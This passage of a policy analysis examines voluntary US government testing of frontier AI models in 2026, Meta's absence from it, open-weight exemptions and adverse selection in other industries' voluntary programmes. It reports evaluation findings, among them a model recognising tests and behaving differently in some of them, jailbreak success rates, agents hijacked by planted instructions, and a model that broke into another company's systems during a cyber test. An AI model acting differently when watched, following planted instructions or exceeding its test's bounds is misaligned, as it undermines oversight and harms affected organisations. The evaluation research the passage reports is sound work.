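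Since then the administration has put more effort into a different voluntary scheme. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) presented the accord as a step back from the June order towards a lighter approach. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will work for the companies, and none of these commitments gives a government institute access to a model.

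### The pause in CAISI's public reports

CAISI's public reports stopped at about the same time. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause the reports while agencies carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Some people in the administration thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI would keep evaluating models and sharing its results within government.

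The pause may have been partial or temporary, because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story, became public.

The pause removes one reason for developers to take part in testing. Unravelling works only if developers with good results can prove them to customers. If CAISI publishes no reports, a developer can still announce that its model did well, as Anthropic did on 30 June, but readers have only its word for it. The pause also makes it harder for outsiders to compare tested models with untested ones.

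### The price of refusing and the price of candour

A developer deciding whether to submit a model now has to weigh a possible delay before release against possible trouble afterwards. A simple calculation shows which developers this pressure should move. Suppose a developer believes there is a probability p that its model has a flaw serious enough for the government to act on, and that a government test would find it. Submitting costs one day of extra work and delay and, if the test finds the flaw, another 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's limited preview. If the developer does not submit, the flaw surfaces after release with probability s, and the government shuts the model down for 19 days, the time that Fable 5 was off the market. Losing a product that customers already rely on is worse than launching late, so count each of those days three times, for a total of 57. Submitting is then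 the cheaper choice when

1 + 13p < 57sp.

If the developer thinks a flaw would surface half the time, it should submit when p is above 1/15.5, or about 6.5 per cent. Each of the other cases below changes one assumption.

| What the developer expects | It should submit if it thinks a serious flaw is more likely than |
|---|---|
| A flaw surfaces half the time | 6.5% |
| A flaw surfaces one time in five | Never worth submitting |
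| A flaw surfaces half the time, but every strong model waits 13 days after submission | 49% |
| A flaw surfaces half the time, and refusing to submit costs two days in itself | Always worth submitting |

The percentages mean little on their own, because the figures of 13 and 19 days come from one case each, the factor of three is a guess, and companies care about many things besides lost days. The differences between the rows are more reliable.

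In the first row, the threat of a shutdown brings developers into testing if they are at least somewhat worried about their models. It has no effect on a developer that is sure its model is safe, which is the kind the unilateralist's curse is about. Such a developer does not expect anything to surface. Harsher shutdowns would lower the 6.5 per cent, but they still would not bring in a developer that puts the risk at zero.

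The second row describes a developer that knows its model has a flaw. If flaws rarely come to light, that developer does better to keep quiet. Amazon's researchers, and others who probe models after release, help make voluntary testing attractive because they raise the chance that a concealed flaw surfaces. They are less likely to expose a flaw that only a government specialist in, say, chemical weapons would recognise.

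GPT-5.6 may belong in the third row. If submitting a strong model brings a delay whatever the test finds, only developers that think a serious flaw is about as likely as not have reason to submit. Developers with weaker models could submit without such a delay. The government would then have caused the worst kind of adverse selection, in which the strongest models stay out of testing.

Only the last row would get the overconfident developer to take part, because the penalty for refusing does not depend on whether anything goes wrong. That penalty might come from official displeasure, lost government contracts, or customers who expect a tested model. Ropes & Gray similarly warned that companies that sit out may face informal pressure or a risk to their reputation as their peers take part.

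The events of June probably made outright refusal riskier for a large American company, since the government had shown that it could take a model off the market in an evening. That pressure should weaken adverse selection, but there is little evidence that it has affected participation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had testing agreements before June, so their participation does not show that pressure brings in developers that would otherwise have stayed out. A company with no agreement would be a better test, and Meta was still one in August.

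Pressure to participate could also move adverse selection inside the programme, where it is harder to see. A developer that is afraid to refuse can still submit a model late, offer narrow access, keep a strong model for internal use, or avoid asking the NSA whether a model qualifies. The Atlantic Council warned that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if disclosures can trigger enforcement, and recommended review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. It also proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. That would have spared Anthropic an order with no stated reasons, but it would also mean that CAISI's findings could lead to a product being shut down, giving developers a new reason to be careful about what they show its evaluators.

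So far, the clearest disadvantage of candour has been OpenAI's 13-day delay. That is modest for a company of its size, and OpenAI then launched with the government's blessing, which its customers may value. The same delay might matter more to a developer racing a rival to market. Because the administration has not published the rules, developers outside the process cannot predict whether they would face a delay of 13 days, 30 days or none, and a company that is already reluctant to take part can easily assume the worst.

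## Meta, the last large American developer without an agreement

On 23 June, eleven days after the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the New York Times reported that officials were pressing Meta to submit its AI models for review (summarised in Guldogan, 2026). The report cited four people familiar with a confidential request the government had emailed. They described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models with CAISI.

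Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan replied, "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon" (Engadget, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). A Commerce Department spokesperson played down the emails as routine work for CAISI, which regularly discusses its agreements with companies (정, in *앤트로픽 미토스 수출통제한 미 정부, 메타에도 AI 안전성 검증 요구*, a Korean newspaper report). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, noted that Meta had not publicly confirmed the emails' contents. The claim that officials were "pressing" Meta therefore rests on the Times's anonymous sources, but Brennan's reply confirms that Meta had no agreement and was negotiating one.

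### Whether Meta signed

There is no known public record of Meta signing an agreement with CAISI in the more than five months between that reply and early December 2026. NIST announced all five earlier agreements on its website, and Meta would have had good reason to publicise a signature after the Times's story, so the lack of an announcement is fairly strong evidence that it had not signed. However, the administration became much more secretive about testing that summer, so an agreement could have gone unannounced. Meta could also have given CAISI a model without signing anything.

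Meta did join the administration's other voluntary scheme. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball lists it among the six companies that signed the accord on internal controls and independent audits in September. Reuters reported that Meta's representatives met officials in December to discuss carrying out the accord. Meta was therefore willing to make safety promises to this administration, but the accord does not give CAISI access to Meta's models.

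### What Meta released in the meantime

Meta released at least six language models after the Times's story. Two were minor releases, Muse Spark 1.2 and a small open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. The table lists the other four and the original Muse Spark, which came out in April.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Parameters | Meta's assessment | Outside testers on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | Probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards | Apollo Research, Irregular, a human red team |
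| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed | The same, and possibly "high risk" for hacking without safeguards | Gray Swan, Irregular |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed | Strongest reasoning mode held back for more safety testing | None known |
| Muse Wonder | October | Closed | Possibly "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards | None known |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open-weight | Met Meta's thresholds for release | None known |

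No government institute is known to have tested any of these models before release. The last three rows are less informative than the first two because Meta published long safety reports for Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, but when it released Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open, it had only promised full reports.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. Meta first asks whether a model without safeguards could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. If it could, or if Meta can't rule it out, Meta treats the model as "high risk" and may release it only once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, Meta concluded that its safeguards had done this. The decision to release Muse Spark therefore depended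 on how well its safeguards worked, and government testers had found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

Private testers did examine Muse Spark. Apollo Research looked for deception, sabotage and attempts to escape oversight, according to *Scheming research*, its list of evaluations. It found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then found that this recognition had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or had influenced the decision to launch. The effect appeared mainly in evaluations whose materials were public. This suggests one advantage of government testing, since institutes keep many of their questions private, although a model might also recognise an unfamiliar test.

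An external red team also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Meta disclosed that attackers who adapted their approach over several messages still got past Muse Spark's refusals 44.6 per cent of the time. The rate was 37.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta let outside developers build Muse Spark 1.1 into their own products, which gave users more freedom in how they ran it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published with the model, put the success rate of attacks on the model's refusals at only 0.5 per cent. It gave the April model's rate as 25.2 per cent, not 44.6, so Meta had evidently changed how it measured or reported the result. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better safeguards and how much from a different measurement. An institute could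 have settled this by running the same test on both models.

Meta had also prepared a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark 1.1, which had not been trained to refuse requests, and used it to measure what the model could do. Developers often give CAISI a version of this kind, and Meta would not have had to build one specially for the government. Testing would still have required security and staff time, and might have delayed the launch.

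A government test before release would probably have been most useful for Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training so that the model would remain safe without the protections on Meta's own services. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta had relied on refusals, measures to deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Meta can't monitor a downloaded model, and a skilled user can remove the refusals. Meta may have removed enough dangerous knowledge to compensate, and the promised report might show that it did, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

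### The August incident

In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, a private firm that tests models' hacking abilities. A configuration error had given the model access to the internet, and it then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's service. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, said the technology news site The Information had identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered part of the company's internal environment. Meta said it was investigating and attributed the incident to the testing environment, not to an escape by the model.

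Irregular said that the cause was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not carried out a sophisticated attack. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models got unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and OpenAI both had agreements with CAISI, so Meta's incident does not show that it was more careless than developers that had signed. There is also little reason to think that an agreement would have prevented the incident, since the error was in a private firm's test.

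Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5 per cent on CyScenarioBench, the firm's own benchmark of attacks that take several stages. If The Information named the right model, a system that failed almost all of those tasks still broke into a real company's systems. The two results are compatible, because the benchmark is meant to be hard and the vulnerability may have been an easy one. A low score on a hard benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a model can do no damage.

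### Whether Meta's models were behind the frontier

It is plausible that Meta stayed out before April 2026 because its models were too weak to be worth testing. Its earlier Llama models had received a "middling reaction", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and Muse Spark was only 27 days old when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements.

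Reports disagreed about how strong Muse Spark was. Engadget called it not quite as powerful as other companies' frontier models, while 정 wrote that the industry rated it close to its main rivals' latest models. Meta's own results suggest that both were right, depending on the subject:

| Test (per cent) | Muse Spark, April | Best rival in Meta's report | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Best rival in Meta's report |
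|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology laboratory problems | 49.7 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Cybench, public hacking challenges | 65.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 100 |
| CyberGym, realistic hacking tasks | 43.5 | 66.6 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |

Muse Spark was well behind its rivals in hacking and level with them in virology. Meta left Claude models out of the virology comparison because they refused too many questions. It took some rivals' hacking scores from their developers' system cards, where the conditions differed slightly, but the gaps in hacking are too large for that to matter much. By July Meta had nearly caught up on the easier hacking challenges but not on the harder ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 also trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding benchmark.

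Being behind in hacking might have made Meta a lower priority for a government mostly worried about cyberattacks, but it doesn't explain why Meta would skip a biosecurity test on a model it had itself rated as probably high risk. The explanation had also weakened by October, when Meta was claiming that its newest closed model rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*.

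### Open models, confidence and unsettled terms

Meta has a history of publishing its models, but a principled objection to government review of open models could at most explain why it did not submit Muse Spark Open, a type of model that the administration had reportedly exempted from its own review framework. Muse Spark was closed when officials sent their emails, and so were Muse Spark 1.1, 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said only that the Muse family would include open models later. Brennan did not mention open models in his reply, and a test before release would not have stopped Meta from publishing a model afterwards.

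Meta's public statements better fit the explanation that it is confident in its own process. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's updated framework as significantly more rigorous than the one it replaced, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes that model as operating within safe margins. A company that believes this could reasonably expect to gain little from another round of tests.

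Meta did work with outsiders, though, including Apollo Research and Irregular, and for Muse Spark 1.1 it also consulted specialists with decades of experience in biodefence. It may have thought that these people could find whatever CAISI would find. That belief is reasonable for ordinary jailbreaks but less so for weapons, where government evaluators may know classified details that private ones do not. Meta's reports also make concealment less likely, because a company hiding bad results would probably not have published a "high risk" rating or Apollo's finding that Muse Spark often recognised tests. Meta could still have left out its worst results.

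Meta explained that it had not settled the terms. The delay to GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's concessions over Fable 5, both within a week or so of the Times's report, gave it good reason to negotiate hard. But nobody has disclosed which terms were in dispute, and the explanation becomes less convincing with each month that Meta doesn't sign. Five other developers had agreed terms, though Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so before the government shut down Fable 5.

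The evidence therefore counts against both a principled defence of open models and a position well behind the frontier as explanations for Meta's lack of an agreement covering its closed models in the autumn. It doesn't show how far the reason was confidence or unsettled terms, partly because a confident developer can hold out for better terms.

Meta's launches are slight evidence for confidence. It released Muse Spark 1.1 16 days after the Times's report, apparently without waiting for an agreement. In September, Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that the model's strongest reasoning mode would arrive "shortly after we finish additional safety testing". Meta was therefore willing to delay part of a launch for safety tests it thought necessary, but it is not known to have delayed any launch for a government test. Drafts of the agreement would be much better evidence, because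 they would show whether Meta objected to particular terms or was just in no hurry to sign.

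## Models the American framework leaves out

Meta could stay outside the voluntary review that the June order created without refusing to take part, because its models may not qualify. At the White House on 4 August 2026, officials told companies that the review framework exempts open-weight models and covers closed models only if their capabilities are state of the art.

### The rules officials described

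The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders know these rules only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined the last two conditions. Under one clause, the framework may not be read as restricting open models after their release.

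Models under review would stay in high-security environments that keep detailed logs of who used them and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that this seems to restrict a company's internal use of its own model. But the restriction would last at most 30 days, and officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so it would not cover internal use before submission.

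News outlets disagreed about whose open models are exempt. The Wall Street Journal described an exemption for open models made by American companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). So did Hess (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*) and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). But sources in a Bloomberg story said the White House had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt from testing (The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Politico mentioned no limit by country (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

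The exemption most likely covers every open-weight model, which would make these accounts compatible. Ramkumar named Nvidia, an American company, among the developers whose open models are exempt, and Axios did not report any limit by country. Ramkumar's sources said the review applies to closed American models, so closed Chinese models would also fall outside it.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry on the same day that they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that open-weight models that were exempt at first might face review later if they made a leap in capability. Such a review would be of little use if the leap were discovered only after release, when anyone could already have a copy.

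### The state-of-the-art condition

According to Ramkumar's sources, the framework covers a closed model if benchmarks show it has state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have models that meet this standard. Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit theirs.

xAI has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May 2026, so CAISI could test a Grok model that the framework left out. Meta has no known agreement with CAISI, so one of its models could go untested by government under both schemes.

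Hacking ability is also a poor predictor of other dangers. A threshold based on hacking could leave out a model like Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which trailed its rivals on the harder hacking tests but was rated by Meta as probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards.

"State of the art" is also a relative standard. A model may lose that status once a rival releases a better one, yet it can still do as much damage. A developer a few months behind could then release a model without review, even if it had the same abilities that put the leader's model under review earlier in the year. Defenders may have reduced the danger by using those months to fix the weaknesses such a model could exploit, but many organisations are slow to do so. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem but would eventually cover almost every new model, including many that give attackers no new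 abilities.

Officials have not defined the standard, so Ramkumar's sources expected that companies and the White House might disagree about which models meet it. As with the classified benchmark, a developer that underestimates its model could leave it out in good faith.

### Why exclusion matters more for open weights

The framework's review was not available for the open models of Nvidia or Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, so the companies' absence is not a sign of overconfidence or concealment.

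The exclusion can still cover models that need testing. A missed flaw can do more harm in an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

Suppose a flaw in a closed model causes one unit of harm a day until the developer fixes it after 30 days, for a total of 30 units. A similar flaw in a weaker open-weight model causes half a unit a day, but if the model stays useful to attackers for a year, the total is about 180 units. A test that led the developer to fix the flaw before release would prevent about six times as much harm in the open-weight model.

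But this assumes that nobody else would publish an equally dangerous open model during the year. On 16 June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was then the open-weight model most capable of hacking. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 by 27 July, 41 days later. If attackers could always switch to another open model after 41 days, fixing the first one would prevent only about 20 units of harm, less than fixing the closed model would.

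The figures for harm are invented, but they help show that testing an open-weight model is most useful when the model would be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability. American open models would not have been the first in hacking in mid-2026, because Chinese open models were ahead. The case for testing American open models is stronger in biology, where Meta's Muse models matched the best closed models on virology problems. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a descendant of those models.

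### How far open models are behind

The exemption matters more because open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by months rather than years. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

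Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match its hacking abilities between August and November 2026. The lag could change, though, and the match may be only partial. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted UK AISI as finding a larger gap outside its narrow cyber tasks. He took this as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding came from UK AISI.

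CAISI's estimate covers more subjects. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models across hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from educational testing, in which a statistical model estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

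1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results, weighting the five subjects equally, and then compared DeepSeek's ability with that of earlier American models. On its published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

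The lag varies widely by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, it scored an estimated 32 per cent, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. An open model may be months behind on average but almost level in the subject that matters, so the average lag is a weak basis for exempting a whole class of models.

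Both institutes may also slightly underestimate what open models can do. An attacker who spends weeks adapting tools to one model could get more out of it than evaluators who run every model in a standard setup.

### Testing without the developer's consent

Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement by downloading them once they are released. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The results came out about eight months after DeepSeek released the oldest of the three, R1, and about six weeks after it released the newest, V3.1.

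The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1. DeepSeek's models also had weaker safeguards. The most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

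These findings are more useful to a business considering DeepSeek than to someone trying to prevent attacks, since an attacker who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. They were also politically welcome, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Their political usefulness doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to look for checks on CAISI's choice of tests.

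CAISI addressed that concern in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out in April 2026 and published on 1 May. It committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of picking them after seeing the results, and it included two whose questions were not public. It ran the model on hardware it rented or owned, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, but CAISI found a lag of about eight months. Because the model's weights were open, outsiders could check DeepSeek's claim without asking the company for anything.

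Testing Kimi K3 was quicker. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They mentioned no agreement with Moonshot. Like CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the report came out despite the reported pause in CAISI's publications.

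| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing exploits, 41 browser vulnerabilities | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities for which the model gained full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The exploit test uses flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The network test simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise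 a model for setting off alarms.

The comparison with American models understates how useful Kimi K3 might be to an attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work, so an attacker who could not get past the American safeguards might get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is much weaker.

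Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. It had first released the model as an online service, which gave evaluators a chance to test it before this irreversible step, but they had only 11 days and ran a narrow set of hacking tests.

### The arguments for and against the exemption

The most practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American review would never reach the Chinese developers of the strongest open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's model family). Another source said the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and that China does not care about that.

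This argument is convincing for Moonshot and Alibaba but has little bearing on Nvidia, Meta or OpenAI, which also publish open models. For them, the argument has to be that users might switch to Chinese models if American developers had to wait up to 30 days while Chinese rivals released immediately. But the review is voluntary, and the government could shorten it for open models or offer it without the limits on employees' access.

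Critics of the exemption worry about competition too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". According to Nolan, some American open-model developers have the opposite worry, that customers will prefer closed models they see as "government-approved". They are also unsure whether they could submit a model. If they can't, a developer with a safe open model cannot prove its safety through the framework, so unravelling cannot work. Customers who do not know the rule might still treat the developer's silence as bad news.

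Supporters also argue that openness improves security. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open-weight models help make AI more secure. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can adapt such models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. These are good reasons to let developers publish open models, but not to skip testing them first, because a developer whose model passes can still publish it.

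The administration could also argue that reviewing the best closed models gives warning of what open ones will be able to do a few months later. That is probably the best argument for concentrating limited staff on closed models. UK AISI, however, concluded from the same lag that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's frontier hacking abilities may be available without the same safeguards. Reviews of closed models would also give no warning of an open model that was unusually strong in one subject, or one whose developer had not removed as much dangerous knowledge as it thought.

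The Biden administration also saw no need to restrict open models for the time being, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*. That judgment came two years before Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, so it carries limited weight now.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. His proposal would remove the incentive to publish weights to avoid review, and it would not depend on developers judging their own risk correctly. Amodei has a commercial reason to want rivals reviewed, because Anthropic competes with open models, many of them much cheaper, but the same reviews would apply to Anthropic.

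The harder problem for his proposal is enforcement abroad. The United States could require a review before anyone hosts or sells a Chinese model in America, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing one in Beijing. Axios reported that the administration had already considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, and had weighed trade restrictions on the developers. Such measures could protect businesses that might otherwise use an unsafe model, but they would do much less against a criminal, who could download the weights from a server in another country.

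## Who joins voluntary programmes in other industries

Too few companies build frontier models for a statistical comparison to show whether the riskiest of them avoid testing. Other industries have run voluntary programmes with hundreds or thousands of participants, and researchers have compared the firms that joined with those that stayed out. Much of this research addresses critics' fear that bad firms would join to look respectable, whereas the concern about AI testing is that overconfident developers will stay away.

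Firms can join a voluntary programme for several reasons at once. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), notes that they may want to cut costs or impress customers and investors, but also to hide a poor record or head off regulation.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which covered more than 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could revoke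 a company's membership for persistent failure, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990. They took the emissions that American factories must report to a public register, the Toxic Release Inventory, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each firm's factories were above or below that level.

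Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. So were firms in dirtier parts of the industry, larger firms, firms with well-known names and firms that concentrated on chemicals. By these estimates, a firm with average characteristics had about a 3 per cent chance of being a member in 1990. Raising its emissions relative to its peers by one standard deviation would increase that chance from 3 to about 5 per cent. A similar increase in the dirtiness of its part of the industry, or eight times as many employees, would increase it from 3 to about 9 per cent. Membership therefore depended more on a firm's size and line of business than on how much it polluted relative to its peers.

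King and Lenox argued that dirtier firms had the most to gain from the cover membership gave them against lawsuits and campaigners. Those firms may also have joined because they had the most to learn, and the data cannot separate the two motives. Large, well-known firms had a different reason to join, because an accident at any chemical plant could hurt their reputations too.

The members then reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so there is only weak evidence that membership made firms worse, but stronger evidence that it failed to make them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and it was the non-members whose reductions sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public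 attention to the firms outside it.

If members reported their emissions more fully than other firms, they would have looked dirtier than they were, which could affect both results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, retested the programme using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a method that corrects for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both papers among those arguing that such programmes can be counter-productive.

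Regulation also influenced who joined. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which firms would become members.

The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King and Lenox's results therefore apply to the 1990s version, in which members assessed their own compliance.

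### Privacy seals on websites

Finding out whether stricter rules would attract different firms requires comparing programmes. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes in a 2003 study of adverse selection. Two competing website seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, also allow a comparison, because one organisation checked applicants more carefully than the other.

Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal certifying that they met its privacy standards. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. SiteAdvisor also installed programs from the sites on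 virtual computers and checked them for spyware.

| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Edelman used Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should reassure a visitor. Let P(s|t) be the probability that a trustworthy site has the seal and P(s|u) the probability that an untrustworthy site has it. Seeing the seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

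P(s|t) > P(s|u).

For TRUSTe the first figure was 0.17 per cent and the second 0.38 per cent, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

TRUSTe rarely punished members. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. It also lost a fee whenever it turned a site away. Edelman estimated that the share of untrustworthy sites among its members nearly doubled between January 2000 and January 2006, assuming that sites untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so. Because a seal made visitors more willing to register and buy, untrustworthy sites had good reason to want one so that they would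 look trustworthy.

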